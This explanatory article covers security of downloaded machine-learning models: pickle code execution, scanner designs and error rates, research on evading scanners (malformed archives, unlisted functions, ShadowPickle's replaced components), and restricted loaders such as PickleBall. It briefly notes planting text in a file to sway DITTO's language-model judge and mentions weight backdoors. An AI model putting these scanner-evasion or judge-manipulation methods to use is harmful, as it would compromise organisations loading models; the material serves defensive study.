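# Model scanning, hardening and role-based access control for machine-learning models in production

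## How a model reaches production, and how loading one can run code

A machine-learning model is in production once staff, customers or other programs depend on its answers. Most organisations lack the data, computing power and expertise to train one from scratch, so they download a model that somebody else trained, adapt it and run it on their own machines. This exposes them to the ordinary risks of outside software and to some risks specific to models.

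Organisations use three kinds of control against these risks. Model scanning means inspecting the model files before anyone loads them. Hardening means patching, configuring and isolating the software and machines that serve the model, so that an attacker has fewer ways to get in and can reach less once inside. Role-based access control (RBAC) means granting permissions to roles, such as "model engineer" or "mortgage adviser", and assigning people and programs to those roles.

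### From the hub to the user

A hypothetical bank wants an assistant that can explain lending rules and summarise customer files for its staff. A data scientist there picks an open-weight language model, one whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that training produced). She downloads it from Hugging Face, the largest model hub, a public site where anyone can share a model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 2.1 million models there. The download is a folder containing the weights, a configuration, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes), templates for laying out a conversation and sometimes Python code. Together, these files are the model artefact.

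At this point the target is the machine that loads the artefact. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers imitate the names of well-known repositories and insert code into model files, much as they have long done with ordinary software packages. An attack that reaches an organisation through something it obtains from outside is a supply-chain attack, and the payload is what the hostile code does when it runs. Researchers have found models on Hugging Face with payloads that collected details of the victim's system, stole credentials or opened a channel through which the attacker could issue commands.

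Hubs differ in how well they protect against this. Hugging Face scans every upload for viruses, lists what each pickle file imports and shows scan results from two outside firms. PyTorch Hub stores no models and fetches them from their authors' GitHub repositories. Kaggle's public documentation describes no malware scan of user-contributed models. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that most hubs and software frameworks address the risk partially at best, often leaving it to the user.

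Once the bank is satisfied with the model, an engineer places it in the model registry, the internal store of models approved for use. She also fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the bank's own documents, and saves the result as a new version. At this stage, attackers target the model's weights. Whoever trained the original could have given it a weight backdoor, which is hidden behaviour activated by a trigger in the input. Someone with write access to the registry could swap one version for another, and someone with read access could steal a model that the bank paid to adapt.

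The approved version then goes to an inference server, the program that loads the model and answers requests to it. Everything that staff type and every customer file they attach passes through this program, so an attacker may now target that data. Like other software, the server has faults. A fault that an attacker can use is called a vulnerability, and a working method of using it is called an exploit. A publicly disclosed vulnerability usually has a CVE, an identifier in a shared public catalogue. Defenders most fear remote code execution, in which an outsider's instructions run on the bank's machine.

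Finally, an adviser reads the answer on her screen. Someone who planted text in a customer file might have influenced that answer. Even without an attacker, the model might repeat information from a record that the adviser has no right to open.

Scanning is supposed to stop every malicious artefact before it reaches a machine that would load it. Hardening is supposed to prevent attackers from breaking in through the serving software, and to keep any who do break in from getting far. RBAC is supposed to restrict people and programs to the models and data that their role requires.

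Loading many models runs a program that came with the download. If loading only copied numbers into memory, scanners would have little to look for.

### Pickle, a file format that is also a program

A model in use exists in memory as a structure of objects, such as arrays of numbers, layers and settings. Serialisation turns that structure into bytes that a program can store or send, and deserialisation rebuilds the objects from the bytes. Most machine-learning work happens in Python, whose built-in serialisation format is pickle. The Hugging Face Hub's documentation page *Pickle Scanning* describes pickle as the default format for model weights in PyTorch, one of the main machine-learning libraries.

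Python's *pickle* module can serialize almost any Python object with little effort from the programmer. But its manual opens with a warning that the module is not secure, that a malicious file can run arbitrary code during loading, and that users should unpickle only data they trust.

The reason is that a pickle file is a sequence of instructions, called opcodes, for a very simple virtual machine. According to comments in Python's source code, this machine has a stack, where most instructions add or remove objects at the top, and a memo, a numbered store for objects the file will need again. It runs each opcode once, from first to last, with no loops, conditional tests or arithmetic. When it reaches the STOP opcode, the object on top of the stack is the result.

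The machine can take four kinds of step that matter for security. It can import a callable (a Python function or class), push arguments onto the stack, invoke the callable with those arguments, and modify the resulting object.

Python's source code includes several harmless pickle files, disassembled opcode by opcode. The short file below comes from one of them, with a STOP at the end. It stores three bytes, the letters abc, in the oldest version of the format, which lacks an opcode for raw bytes. The table omits the opcodes that copy objects into the memo because they don't change the stack.

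| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL `_codecs encode` | Imports the function `encode` from the module `_codecs` | `encode` |
| MARK | Pushes a marker | `encode`, marker |
| UNICODE `abc` | Pushes a piece of text | `encode`, marker, `"abc"` |
| UNICODE `latin1` | Pushes the name of a text encoding | `encode`, marker, `"abc"`, `"latin1"` |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into one group and removes the marker | `encode`, `("abc", "latin1")` |
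| REDUCE | Calls the function with the group as its arguments and puts the result in their place | `b"abc"` |
| STOP | Takes the top object off the stack and returns it | empty |

The file contains instructions for building an object, not the finished object. Following those instructions means importing a function and calling it.

Modifying an object works the same way. Another of Python's examples stores an object with a single attribute, `value`, set to 42. The file's first opcodes import and call a function that creates the object without any attributes and leaves it on the stack. The next opcodes push an empty dictionary above it and add the entry `value: 42`. The opcode BUILD then takes the dictionary off the stack and copies its entry into the object. If the object's class has its own method for restoring saved state, BUILD calls that method with the dictionary, so this step can run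 code too.

None of the seven opcodes in the table is specific to `encode`. The two names after GLOBAL are plain text, and whoever writes the file chooses them. Python's manual states that unpickling imports any class or function named in the data by default. If a file names a function that deletes a directory, the machine looks it up and calls it the same way it would a function that rebuilds an array.

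Two limits of the pickle format offer little protection. Pickle stores functions by name, without their code, so an attacker cannot put his own function in the file. However, he can name functions included in every Python installation that run text as a program. Pickle's instruction language also lacks loops and tests. *Never a dill moment*, a 2021 article by the security firm Trail of Bits, notes that this language is very limited, but that its GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions give access to all of Python. GLOBAL is dangerous even without a call after it, because importing a Python module runs the code in that module.

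The victim may also notice nothing. In a demonstration in Hugging Face's documentation, a doctored file ran an added instruction and then returned exactly the data its recipient expected. Such instructions run while the file loads, before the model has answered any questions, so a data scientist at the bank who loads an unknown file "just to test it" has already run whatever it contained.

Up to version 2.2, Python's unpickling code checked whether a callable was marked as safe. Python's developers removed these checks in version 2.3 and abandoned, in the words of the source code, "any pretense that it might be safe" to load pickles from untrusted parties. They explained that nobody had done the security analysis needed to promise safety, and that no use of pickle seemed to justify the effort.

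A defender cannot simply reject every file that imports and calls something, because harmless models do both. She has to decide which callables are acceptable, using either a denylist, which blocks the listed callables and allows all others, or an allowlist, which allows only the listed ones. Most model scanners, which inspect a file without running it, use denylists of dangerous callables, according to Kellas and colleagues, while restricted loaders, which do run the file, use allowlists. *SafePickle* (2026) points out that a restricted loader is already processing a possibly hostile file, so a gap in its restrictions can do immediate harm. Both kinds of list produce false positives and false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that a tool wrongly flags or blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of malicious files that it wrongly passes.

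A list of callables also misses part of the danger. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sensitive opcodes into those that import, invoke or alter. Opcodes that alter usually fill a list or dictionary the file has just created, but they can also change an object that belongs to the running Python program, which can affect what later opcodes do. In that case, the name of an imported object is a poor guide to what the file does.

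### Formats between program and data

Digregorio and colleagues distinguish code-based formats such as pickle, which store the model's objects as executable code, from data-based formats, which describe the model declaratively, for instance in JSON. They also distinguish files from which a program can rebuild the complete model from files that hold only weights or settings and need a model definition from elsewhere. Files that can rebuild the complete model tend to be code-based, because a format that can represent any model has to be very expressive.

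The safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, gives up nearly all of that expressiveness. It stores only the values of the weights, so loading it takes very few kinds of operation. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, Hugging Face made the format because anyone can upload to its hub and no existing format met all its requirements. The model's architecture has to come from elsewhere, usually a library the user has already installed, but sometimes Python code in the same artefact. GGUF, released in August 2023, is designed to load large language models quickly. Qin and colleagues group it with safetensors because both restrict a file's contents to a predefined schema. Both are data-only formats, meaning that their designers intended them to hold numbers and descriptions but no instructions for Python to carry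 out.

SavedModel, a format from Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, is harder to classify as data or code. It stores weights, optional extra files and a structured description. That description is a computational graph, a network of operations applied to the model's numbers, and TensorFlow's security documentation states that models are programs. Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs To Create Malicious AI Models*, still consider SavedModel inherently more secure than pickle because it does not let a file run arbitrary Python code directly. Digregorio and colleagues are more critical and list arbitrary code execution as possible by design.

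Specifying what runs, and when, narrows the disagreement. Malware needs to read and write files and to send and receive data over a network. Nabeel and Starov found standard TensorFlow operations, some meant for debugging or printing, that provide each of these abilities and remain in a saved model. They built one demonstration model that sent a file's contents to an outside server and another that wrote a hostile file to disk. Both acted when the victim asked the model for a prediction, so a bank that monitored only loading would have missed them.

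ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, also stores a graph. According to Digregorio and colleagues, converting a model to ONNX discards the original Python object, and the graph can contain only a limited set of predefined operators. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) nevertheless lists ONNX beside pickle among the formats into which an attacker can inject code that runs on loading, which is hard to reconcile with that design. Kellas and colleagues say that both ONNX and SavedModel permit operations that an attacker could abuse in specific settings, but that nobody has yet observed a real attack that did so. On this evidence, ONNX is closer to the data-only formats than SavedModel is, though it is not one of them.

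| Format | What the file holds | What a hostile file can do by design |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding almost any Python object | Call any function that Python can import, during loading |
| SavedModel | A graph of TensorFlow operations, and weights | Use file and network operations when the model runs |
| ONNX | A graph of predefined operators, and weights | Use whatever those operators allow |
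| GGUF | Weights and descriptions in a fixed schema | Make no calls into Python |
| safetensors | Values of the weights | Make no calls into Python |

The last column describes only the formats, and the software that reads them can still have faults. Digregorio and colleagues insist that a file format alone cannot guarantee safe loading.

### How common pickle still is

Hugging Face advises users to choose safetensors instead of pickle files for production. The share of models that follow this advice depends on which models one counts.

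Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points over about two years. By the last, in March 2025, the sample had grown to 16,661 repositories, 44.9% of which contained pickle. Earlier estimates by other researchers ranged from 41% to 55%. Pickle was the only format for 21% of models, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Downloads were still rising. Repositories with only pickle were downloaded over 400 million times a month, and those with both pickle and safetensors 1.7 billion times, although download counts do not show which file people loaded.

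Qin and colleagues found a far lower figure. Of 10,023 repositories, again with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle. However, all 10,023 were new, created between July 2025 and June 2026.

The surveys also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions, which are imperfect because frameworks often wrap a pickle inside an archive and use the same extension for files that contain none. Qin and colleagues also started with extensions, and collected 10,125 suspect files. They counted 8,859 as pickle because Hugging Face's pickle scan had returned a valid result for them. They checked the other 1,266 by other means, such as loading the file in an isolated container, and found that 685 needed pickle, 580 did not and one was inaccessible. The check therefore removed about 6% of the suspect files. If the earlier survey had a similar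 error, correcting it would lower the 44.9% by a few points, and most of the gap would remain.

Most of the gap probably comes from the age of the repositories. A survey of all popular models includes older ones whose owners never converted them, or converted them but kept the pickle file for users with older software. A survey of the past year's models shows what developers choose now, which is mostly formats other than pickle. Neither figure gives the share of pickle among all popular models in late 2026, which presumably lies between the two.

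Some new models that still use pickle are widely used. The most popular pickle file that Qin and colleagues found had 7.2 million downloads a month, and publishers of these files included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

If the bank's language model dates from the past year, it will most likely arrive without any pickle, but the smaller models around it may still use the format. For example, the bank might also want to pick out the names of people and companies in customers' letters. One candidate is `flair/ner-english-fast`, which does this for English text and has more than a million downloads. It is a pickle, though Kellas and colleagues reviewed its code by hand and found it harmless.

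## How model scanners decide, and how often they are wrong

Most model scanners first find the pickle inside the model file, unpacking an archive if necessary. They then read its opcodes without executing them, list every callable the file would import, and apply a rule to those names. The older scanners differ mainly in that rule, while some newer tools look at what the file does with its imports or ignore the names altogether.

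### Scanners that check names

ModelScan, an open-source tool from the security company Protect AI, uses a denylist. It reports a dangerous import if a file imports a callable on the list, such as a function that runs text as code, and otherwise reports no issue. Harmless models with unusual imports mostly pass, but ModelScan also misses any attack whose functions are not on the list. The developers can add an entry after each newly disclosed attack.

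Fickling, made by Trail of Bits, can use an allowlist instead. It rebuilds the pickle program as a tree of Python statements and flags every import that the list does not contain. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* sets out four conditions for calling an import safe:

- It cannot run code or lead to code running, in any form.
- It cannot read or set the attributes or items of an object.
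- It cannot import other Python objects or get hold of ones already loaded.
- It cannot start another round of deserialisation, even indirectly.

The company argues that a file whose imports all meet these conditions cannot carry an exploit. But the second condition rules out Python's `getattr`, which reads an attribute of an object and which many harmless image-recognition models need in order to load.

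Fickling's error rate depends heavily on its allowlist. The default list permits only a few built-in types, such as `set` and `bool`, so almost every real model fails the scan. For machine learning, Trail of Bits compiled a longer list from the imports of 3,000 pickle files in the most popular Hugging Face repositories. In the company's own test, Fickling with the longer list caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The clean files also came from public Hugging Face repositories, so the pass rate may be lower for models built with less common libraries.

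PickleScan, the open-source tool behind Hugging Face's pickle scan, checks a file's imports against a list of dangerous ones and a list of harmless ones. A file with any dangerous import is rated "unsafe", and a file with only harmless imports is rated "safe". A file with unlisted imports but no dangerous ones is rated "caution", which leaves the decision to the user. Of the 8,859 recent files for which Qin and colleagues found a scan result, 5,840 were "safe", 2,998 (about a third) were "caution" and 21 were "unsafe".

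The bank would meet this problem with `flair/ner-english-fast`, the model that finds names in customers' letters. Hugging Face's scan flags some of the model's imports as needing attention. To review the model by hand, Kellas and colleagues had to check its operations against the flair library's source code. Few users will do that for every download. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, expect people to stop reading such warnings after enough false alarms. They add that many functions an attacker could abuse have innocent-looking names, so even a careful reader may miss them.

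### Scanners that check behaviour or context

ModelTracer, a research tool, loads the file and records the resulting system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system. It raises an alarm if the file starts another program, opens a network socket, connects to another machine or changes a file's permissions. Because ModelTracer checks these actions, an attacker can't evade it just by using a function with an unfamiliar name.

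ModelTracer, though, has to run the file to gather its evidence. It therefore needs an isolated machine, and Qin and colleagues left it out of their comparison as unsafe for local use. It also records only what the file does during that run. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) point out in *ShadowPickle* that a payload can check whether it is in a virtual machine and do nothing if it is.

*SafePickle* (February 2026) describes a trained classifier that uses the proportion of each opcode in a file. If 30 of 1,000 opcodes are REDUCE, the value for REDUCE is 0.03. The best version feeds these proportions to a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The classifier does not use function names or arguments, so replacing `encode` in the seven-opcode example above with a destructive function would not change the proportions or the verdict.

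The results support this concern about a classifier that uses only proportions, since the patterns it learned from one collection evidently did not carry over well to another. On the test portion of SafePickle's own collection of 648 harmless and 79 malicious files, the classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious files and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones. When the developers applied the same classifier to the files that Kellas and colleagues had collected, it caught 93.0% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the harmless ones.

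SafePickle's summary scores also need caution. The F1 score combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are correct. SafePickle reports an F1 of 81.2% for its classifier on the second collection, below the 86.8% it gives for PickleScan. But applying the two detection rates to the 255 harmless and 82 malicious files listed for that collection gives an F1 of about 59%. SafePickle also reports that ModelScan flagged every harmless file in both collections, while two other research groups measured false-alarm rates of 4.9% and 6.3%. SafePickle's result looks like a fault in the test set-up. The better evidence for SafePickle is that it flagged nine malicious files packaged to defeat scanners, when the older tools could not read most of those files.

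DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to establish what each sensitive operation is for. It works in four steps:

1. It opens the model with the loading function that the user would normally call, such as PyTorch's. The framework unpacks the file, and DITTO intercepts the pickle just before deserialisation.
2. It works through the opcodes. Routine ones it carries out, but it only writes a record of any import, call or alteration that goes beyond a short list of safe callables. Each record includes the values involved and the earlier records on which it depends.
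3. It discards records that have no bearing on a sensitive operation. On average this reduces 2,995 records to 404.
4. It sends the rest to a language model, with the instruction that a harmless file should call functions only to load the model's structure and weights. The language model returns a verdict and its reasons.

One malicious model from Hugging Face produced 258 records, and DITTO kept two. Those two showed the file importing Python's `eval`, which runs text as code, and calling it on a string the attacker had written. For a harmless image-recognition model, the records showed `getattr` fetching an ordinary method of one of the model's components. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged this model because of the name `getattr`, but DITTO passed it.

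### Measured error rates

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO and three older scanners on PickleBench, their collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. It includes 706 popular files that they inspected by hand and found harmless, nine attack files that they built, and the files that Kellas and colleagues gathered.

| Scanner | Files read, of 1,051 | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Seconds per file |
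|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.162 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% | 0.206 |
| Fickling, default allowlist | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.247 |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0.7% | 0% | 4.211 |

The two error rates cover only the files that a scanner managed to read. Seven of the malicious files had pickles inside unusual packaging that none of the older scanners could read, so those seven count as neither hits nor misses. PickleScan's 0% means it caught all 85 of the malicious files it could read. ModelScan missed seven of the 83 it could read and could not read the other nine, so it raised no alarm about malicious content for 16 of the 92, or 17%.

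If the bank's registry accepts a model whenever the scanner reports no problem, it will let in attacks hidden in files the scanner couldn't read. Rejecting every unreadable file prevents this but also blocks harmless models. ModelScan has a much lower false-positive rate than PickleScan, but this gives it little advantage once unread files count as rejections. It wrongly flagged about 37 harmless files in the test and failed to read another 209, so the stricter policy would reject 26% of the harmless files, compared with 30% for PickleScan.

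DITTO did far better than the others, but its developers assembled the benchmark and included a type of attack they had discovered. It missed none of the 92 attacks in the test, but even if future attacks resemble those, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. Over three runs, DITTO produced 20 false alarms. In 13 of them, the records lacked the information needed to show that an operation was harmless. In the other seven, the language model described harmless behaviour but still called the file malicious.

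DITTO's accuracy also depends on the language model it uses. The figures in the table come from a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When Qin and colleagues substituted GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, although false alarms fell from seven to three. The missed files were obvious demonstrations of an attack, such as a file that ran a system command only to print a message. GPT-4.1-nano apparently classified them as safe because they did no harm, but the same method could have run any command. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no errors. A bank that changed the language model behind such a scanner would need to test it again, because a change meant to save money could raise the miss rate from zero to about a quarter.

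Using a language model brings two further risks. The first is that an attacker can put text in the file to influence the verdict. Qin and colleagues tried this once, hiding an attack behind a claim that the operations were standard, and DITTO still recognised the attack. One preliminary trial is weak evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker. The second risk is that the default version sends its records to an outside provider, which could be a problem if the bank trained the scanned model on its own documents.

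Kellas and colleagues had earlier tested ModelScan and ModelTracer on 252 harmless and 84 malicious files:

| Scanner | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 40 of 84 (47.6%) | 0 of 252 (0%) |

Five of ModelScan's nine misses used callables missing from its denylist. Three fetched a further payload during loading, which a tool that never runs the file could not detect. The last contained more than one STOP opcode, and ModelScan stopped reading at the first. That file would do nothing if a user loaded it normally, but another malicious file could use the content after the first STOP. Qin and colleagues later judged that one of the 84 files labelled as malicious was harmless, so these miss rates may be off by about a percentage point.

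ModelTracer missed so many because it does not flag reading or writing files. When Pradhan and colleagues tested it on 3,000 malicious files of their own, it caught 2,681, or 89%. Their payloads mostly ran system commands or opened connections to an outside machine, which tend to involve the system calls it does flag. Its miss rate therefore depends more on the attacks in the test than on any fixed property of the tool.

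Hugging Face's own labels also produce false alarms. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found them all harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a popular image-recognition model, that needed `getattr` to load. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling also flagged all 21. The sample covered only repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, where malicious files are probably rarest, so the label may be more reliable elsewhere on the hub.

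### Why most alarms are false

The practical meaning of a 0.7% false-positive rate depends on how rare malicious files are. Suppose that one file in 10,000 is malicious, so a million files include 100 malicious ones. A scanner that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 0.7% of the 999,900 harmless files also raises about 7,000 false alarms, which means that only about 1.4% of its alarms are real.

At PickleScan's false-positive rate of 28.7%, the same million files produce about 287,000 false alarms and the same 100 true ones. An analyst would have to examine an average of nearly 2,900 flagged files to find one malicious file. At ten minutes per file, that would take about 480 hours, compared with 12 hours at a rate of 0.7%.

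The figure of one in 10,000 is assumed but plausible. Pradhan and colleagues cite a study that scanned about 760,000 models on Hugging Face and found 91 malicious ones, or one in 8,400. They also cite a smaller study that found 14 in 12,793, or one in about 900. Both counts leave out malicious models that the researchers' detectors missed. If the true share were one in 900, about 14% of the alarms from a scanner with a 0.7% false-positive rate would be real.

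These numbers matter most to a hub, which scans every upload. Checking a million files one after another on the laptop used in the test would take DITTO about 49 days and PickleScan about two and a half days. If the bank considers only 20 pickle files a year, a false-alarm rate of 28.7% means about six false alarms. Its engineers could investigate each of those properly, so missed attacks are the greater worry for an organisation of that size.

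### Does a clean scan make a file safe to load?

The data scientist at the bank can conclude from a clean scan that a file is safe to load only if the scanner reads the same content as the loader and its rules cover every dangerous operation. Liu and colleagues tested both conditions in August 2025 using PickleCloak, an analysis tool they had built. They scanned their malicious files with PickleScan, ModelScan and two services on Hugging Face, one run by Hugging Face itself and the other by Protect AI.

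#### Whether the scanner reads what the loader reads

Loading a model usually involves more than reading a pickle. The loader may have to open an archive, decompress its contents or recognise an old file layout that it can still read but no longer writes. An archive can also contain other archives. A scanner that does not reproduce all these steps may miss the pickle that the loader reads.

Liu and colleagues found 22 routes from the public loading functions of five widely used machine-learning libraries to the code that runs a pickle. At the end of each route they placed a payload that every scanner should recognise, so a miss would suggest that the scanner had failed to read the file. All four scanners missed the payload on 19 routes. The best, Protect AI's service, detected it on the other three, but not in every variant.

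They also found nine kinds of malformed file that could make a scanner stop with an error, seven of which got past all four scanners. In each case, the scanner gave up on a file that the loader could still process. Attackers have used this weakness in practice. SafePickle's test files included four corrupted pickles from a known incident on Hugging Face, designed to run code during loading while defeating static scanners.

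DITTO largely avoids the problem by unpacking the file with the framework that will later load the model. By default it picks the framework from the file's extension, which can lead to the wrong choice, but a user who knows the right loading function can specify it. The premise holds only if the bank scans the file with the same loading function that it uses in production.

#### Whether the rules cover every dangerous operation

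A denylist is complete only if its developers know every function that an attacker could misuse. Liu and colleagues searched Python's standard library and three common packages, NumPy, SymPy and Pandas, and found 133 such functions. Most are ordinary utilities that internally run code, read files or write files, and four only help to connect the others. A program found candidates, a language model wrote code to test them, and 104 passed the researchers' checks. The researchers found the other 29 by hand.

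Protect AI's service missed 89% of the 133, and the other three scanners missed nearly all of them. These results depend partly on what counts as detection. Hugging Face's scan lists unfamiliar imports for the user to consider, but Liu and colleagues did not count that as detection. A bank that rejected every file marked "caution" would stop more of these attacks, but it would also have rejected a third of the files in Qin and colleagues' sample.

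Two open-source scanners still missed most attacks of this kind after public disclosure. In July 2026 Pradhan and colleagues tested the latest versions of the open-source tools on 57 malicious files that Liu and colleagues had built from such functions. PickleScan flagged seven and ModelScan flagged none. ModelTracer flagged 45 because it monitors what the functions do. Fickling flagged all 57, but it also flagged 94% of the harmless files in the same study.

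Some attacks hide the dangerous function's name from the scanner. Pickle lets a file refer to a callable by a number, which Python looks up in a table. Qin and colleagues found that a file can change the table first, so that the number refers to a different function. ModelScan read both of their test files and flagged neither. PickleScan flagged both, but only because it did not recognise the module that manages the table. Fickling failed to read either file.

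Allowlists are vulnerable in a different way because they approve names, and a name is only as safe as the code it refers to on the machine that loads the model. *ShadowPickle* exploits this gap. In its strongest variant, the victim first installs a software package that the attacker has recommended alongside the model. The package replaces a standard Python component with an altered one, which the model file then imports under its usual, approved name. A scanner that examines only the model file detects nothing unusual, because the hostile change is outside that file.

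Pradhan and colleagues made 1,000 malicious files for each of three variants. They call this collection PickleBench, but it is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name that Qin and colleagues used. Two of the variants work without replacing anything, one by using a package that can run code and the other by using an extra code file supplied with the model. The table shows how many files each of five open-source tools flagged.

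| Tool | Package that can run code | Extra code file | Replaced component | Harmless files flagged, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |

The variant that replaces a component evaded detection in 63% of these tests, averaged across five very different tools. PickleScan and ModelScan missed every file. Fickling caught every file but also flagged 94% of harmless ones, so its alerts are weak evidence that a file is malicious. The effect of replacing an approved component is clearest for PyTorch's loader, which enforces an allowlist during loading and whose detections fell from 1,000 to 39.

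Pradhan and colleagues claim to have evaded ten scanners and four hubs, but only one of those hubs, Hugging Face, scanned the uploaded files. Hugging Face runs five of the ten scanners, and the researchers gave these only a few sample files to avoid filling the hub with malware. None of the five flagged the basic version of the strongest variant, though the hub's pickle scan marked the other two variants as suspicious. ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for models, and OpenCSG had one but did not run it on the uploaded files.

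ShadowPickle also needs more cooperation from the victim than an ordinary malicious pickle, because someone has to install the package. Pradhan and colleagues found 31 files listing packages for the user to install among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face, so users do encounter such requests, but not often. A bank that installs Python packages only from its own approved collection would block the strongest variant before the model arrived.

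Neither premise therefore holds for today's list-based scanners. DITTO comes closer to satisfying both, but its language model makes judgements with a measured error rate and does not prove that a file is safe. Even a perfect analysis of the pickle would miss harmful content in other parts of the artefact, such as templates and configuration, and would not detect a backdoor in the trained weights.

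### Fixes, and scanning as a filter

Vendors have closed some of these gaps. Protect AI accepted several reports from Liu and colleagues, including some on nested archives, compressed files and unlisted functions. It updated its online scanner and paid them $6,000. More than 40 reports were still awaiting review when they published. Keras, a machine-learning library, removed one way of reaching pickle in version 3.9.0.

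Other developers were less willing or able to act. NVIDIA closed one route in its NeMo toolkit but postponed action on another for a year, saying it could not currently fix the problem without making the software unusable. The TorchServe team, whose program serves PyTorch models, considered the reported behaviour an intended feature. Every scanner must be able to follow any unusual route that a loader keeps.

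Pradhan and colleagues proposed a different remedy for their own attack. They modified Fickling and PyTorch's loader to check whether anyone had tampered with the Python environment, which raised F1 scores for detection by 5% and 19% respectively. They also recommended that hubs scan the lists of packages users are asked to install, since the attack uses those packages as well as the model file.

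Scanning is still useful despite these failures, because most attackers do not use the latest research. Pradhan and colleagues also ran PickleScan and ModelScan on 85 malicious files that an earlier study had collected from Hugging Face, and each tool flagged 84. The sample favours attacks that are easy to detect, because researchers could collect only files that somebody had already identified. Still, the result shows that these tools can catch most of the crude malware that people have uploaded.

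The same arithmetic as before gives a rough estimate of how much a clean result lowers the risk. With one malicious file in 10,000 and ModelScan's measured error rates on the files it could read, about eight malicious files would pass per million scanned, along with some 951,000 harmless ones. The risk that a passed file is malicious falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 113,000. If every attacker instead used functions like those that Liu and colleagues found, and 89% of the malicious files got through, the risk would be about one in 10,700, hardly better than for an unscanned file. A clean scan therefore greatly reduces the risk from careless attackers, but does little to reduce the risk from those who have tested their files on the same scanner.

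The bank therefore has good reason to scan every pickle and reject any file that the scanner flags or cannot read, unless an engineer has reviewed it. A clean scan alone does not justify loading a file from an unknown source on a machine with access to customer data. Trail of Bits claims strong security guarantees for its allowlist but still advises users to avoid pickle where they can and choose safer formats such as safetensors.

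## Restricted loaders and data-only formats

A model scanner protects the bank only if it detects a malicious file. The bank can also make dangerous operations unavailable, so that a malicious file fails even if it goes undetected. A restricted loader does this for pickle by running the file's opcodes but stopping at any callable outside its allowlist. A data-only format is stricter because it contains no instructions for the loader to run.

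A missing entry in a scanner's denylist can let an attack through unnoticed, while a missing entry in a restricted loader's allowlist stops a harmless model from loading, which the user notices at once. Gaps in an allowlist are therefore more of an inconvenience than a security problem, unless the user responds by switching the loader off.

### PyTorch's weights-only loader

PyTorch has included a restricted loader, the weights-only unpickler, since version 1.13. At first users had to request it by setting `weights_only=True` in `torch.load`, but it has been the default since version 2.6.

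Each time a file names a callable to import, the loader checks the name against a short, fixed list, mostly of PyTorch functions that ordinary weight files need. If the name is on the list, the loader imports the callable. Otherwise, it stops with an error. A file that named a function for deleting directories would fail at GLOBAL, the first of the seven opcodes in the earlier example, before the function could be called. The loader also limits which objects the opcode BUILD can modify.

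This list suits models saved as plain weights, but many libraries also save their own classes, settings and training records. Kellas and colleagues estimated how often this would make a loader refuse a model. They took the 1,500 most popular of 4,553 repositories that offered models only in pickle format, and tried to identify the callables in each file without running it. This worked for 1,426 repositories, of which 219 (15.4%) held at least one model that a loader using the default list would refuse. Users downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

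Only 36 callables caused all these refusals, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers. PyTorch lets users add callables to its allowlist, but they have to work out for themselves which are safe.

Some libraries turn off the weights-only loader automatically. To load `flair/ner-english-fast`, the bank's data scientist would follow the model's documentation and call flair's own loading function, which turns the loader off because flair models need callables that are not on the list. She could assume that the default in her recent version of PyTorch protects her and still load the file with no restrictions. Pradhan and colleagues report that models from Ultralytics, which publishes recent versions of YOLO, and from the library FastAI also require users to turn the loader off.

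### How PickleBall writes a policy for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which replaces the single fixed list with a separate policy for each library. It relies on the idea that a harmless pickle calls only what it needs to rebuild the model. People who share models rarely publish the program that trained and saved them, so PickleBall bases each policy on the library's definition of the model's class.

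Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a small library. Its class `Model` has one attribute, `weights`, which belongs to the class `Tensor`. `Tensor` has a special method, `__reduce__`, which specifies the function that pickle should call to rebuild a tensor. Here that function is `read_weights_to_tensor`. PickleBall analyses the library as follows:

1. It starts with `Model`, which has no `__reduce__` method. It adds `Model` to the permitted imports and puts `Tensor`, the type of its attribute, in a queue.
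2. It takes `Tensor` from the queue and finds the `__reduce__` method. It adds `read_weights_to_tensor` to both the permitted imports and the permitted invocations.
3. It checks the types of that function's arguments. The only argument is a file name, which is plain text, so the analysis ends.

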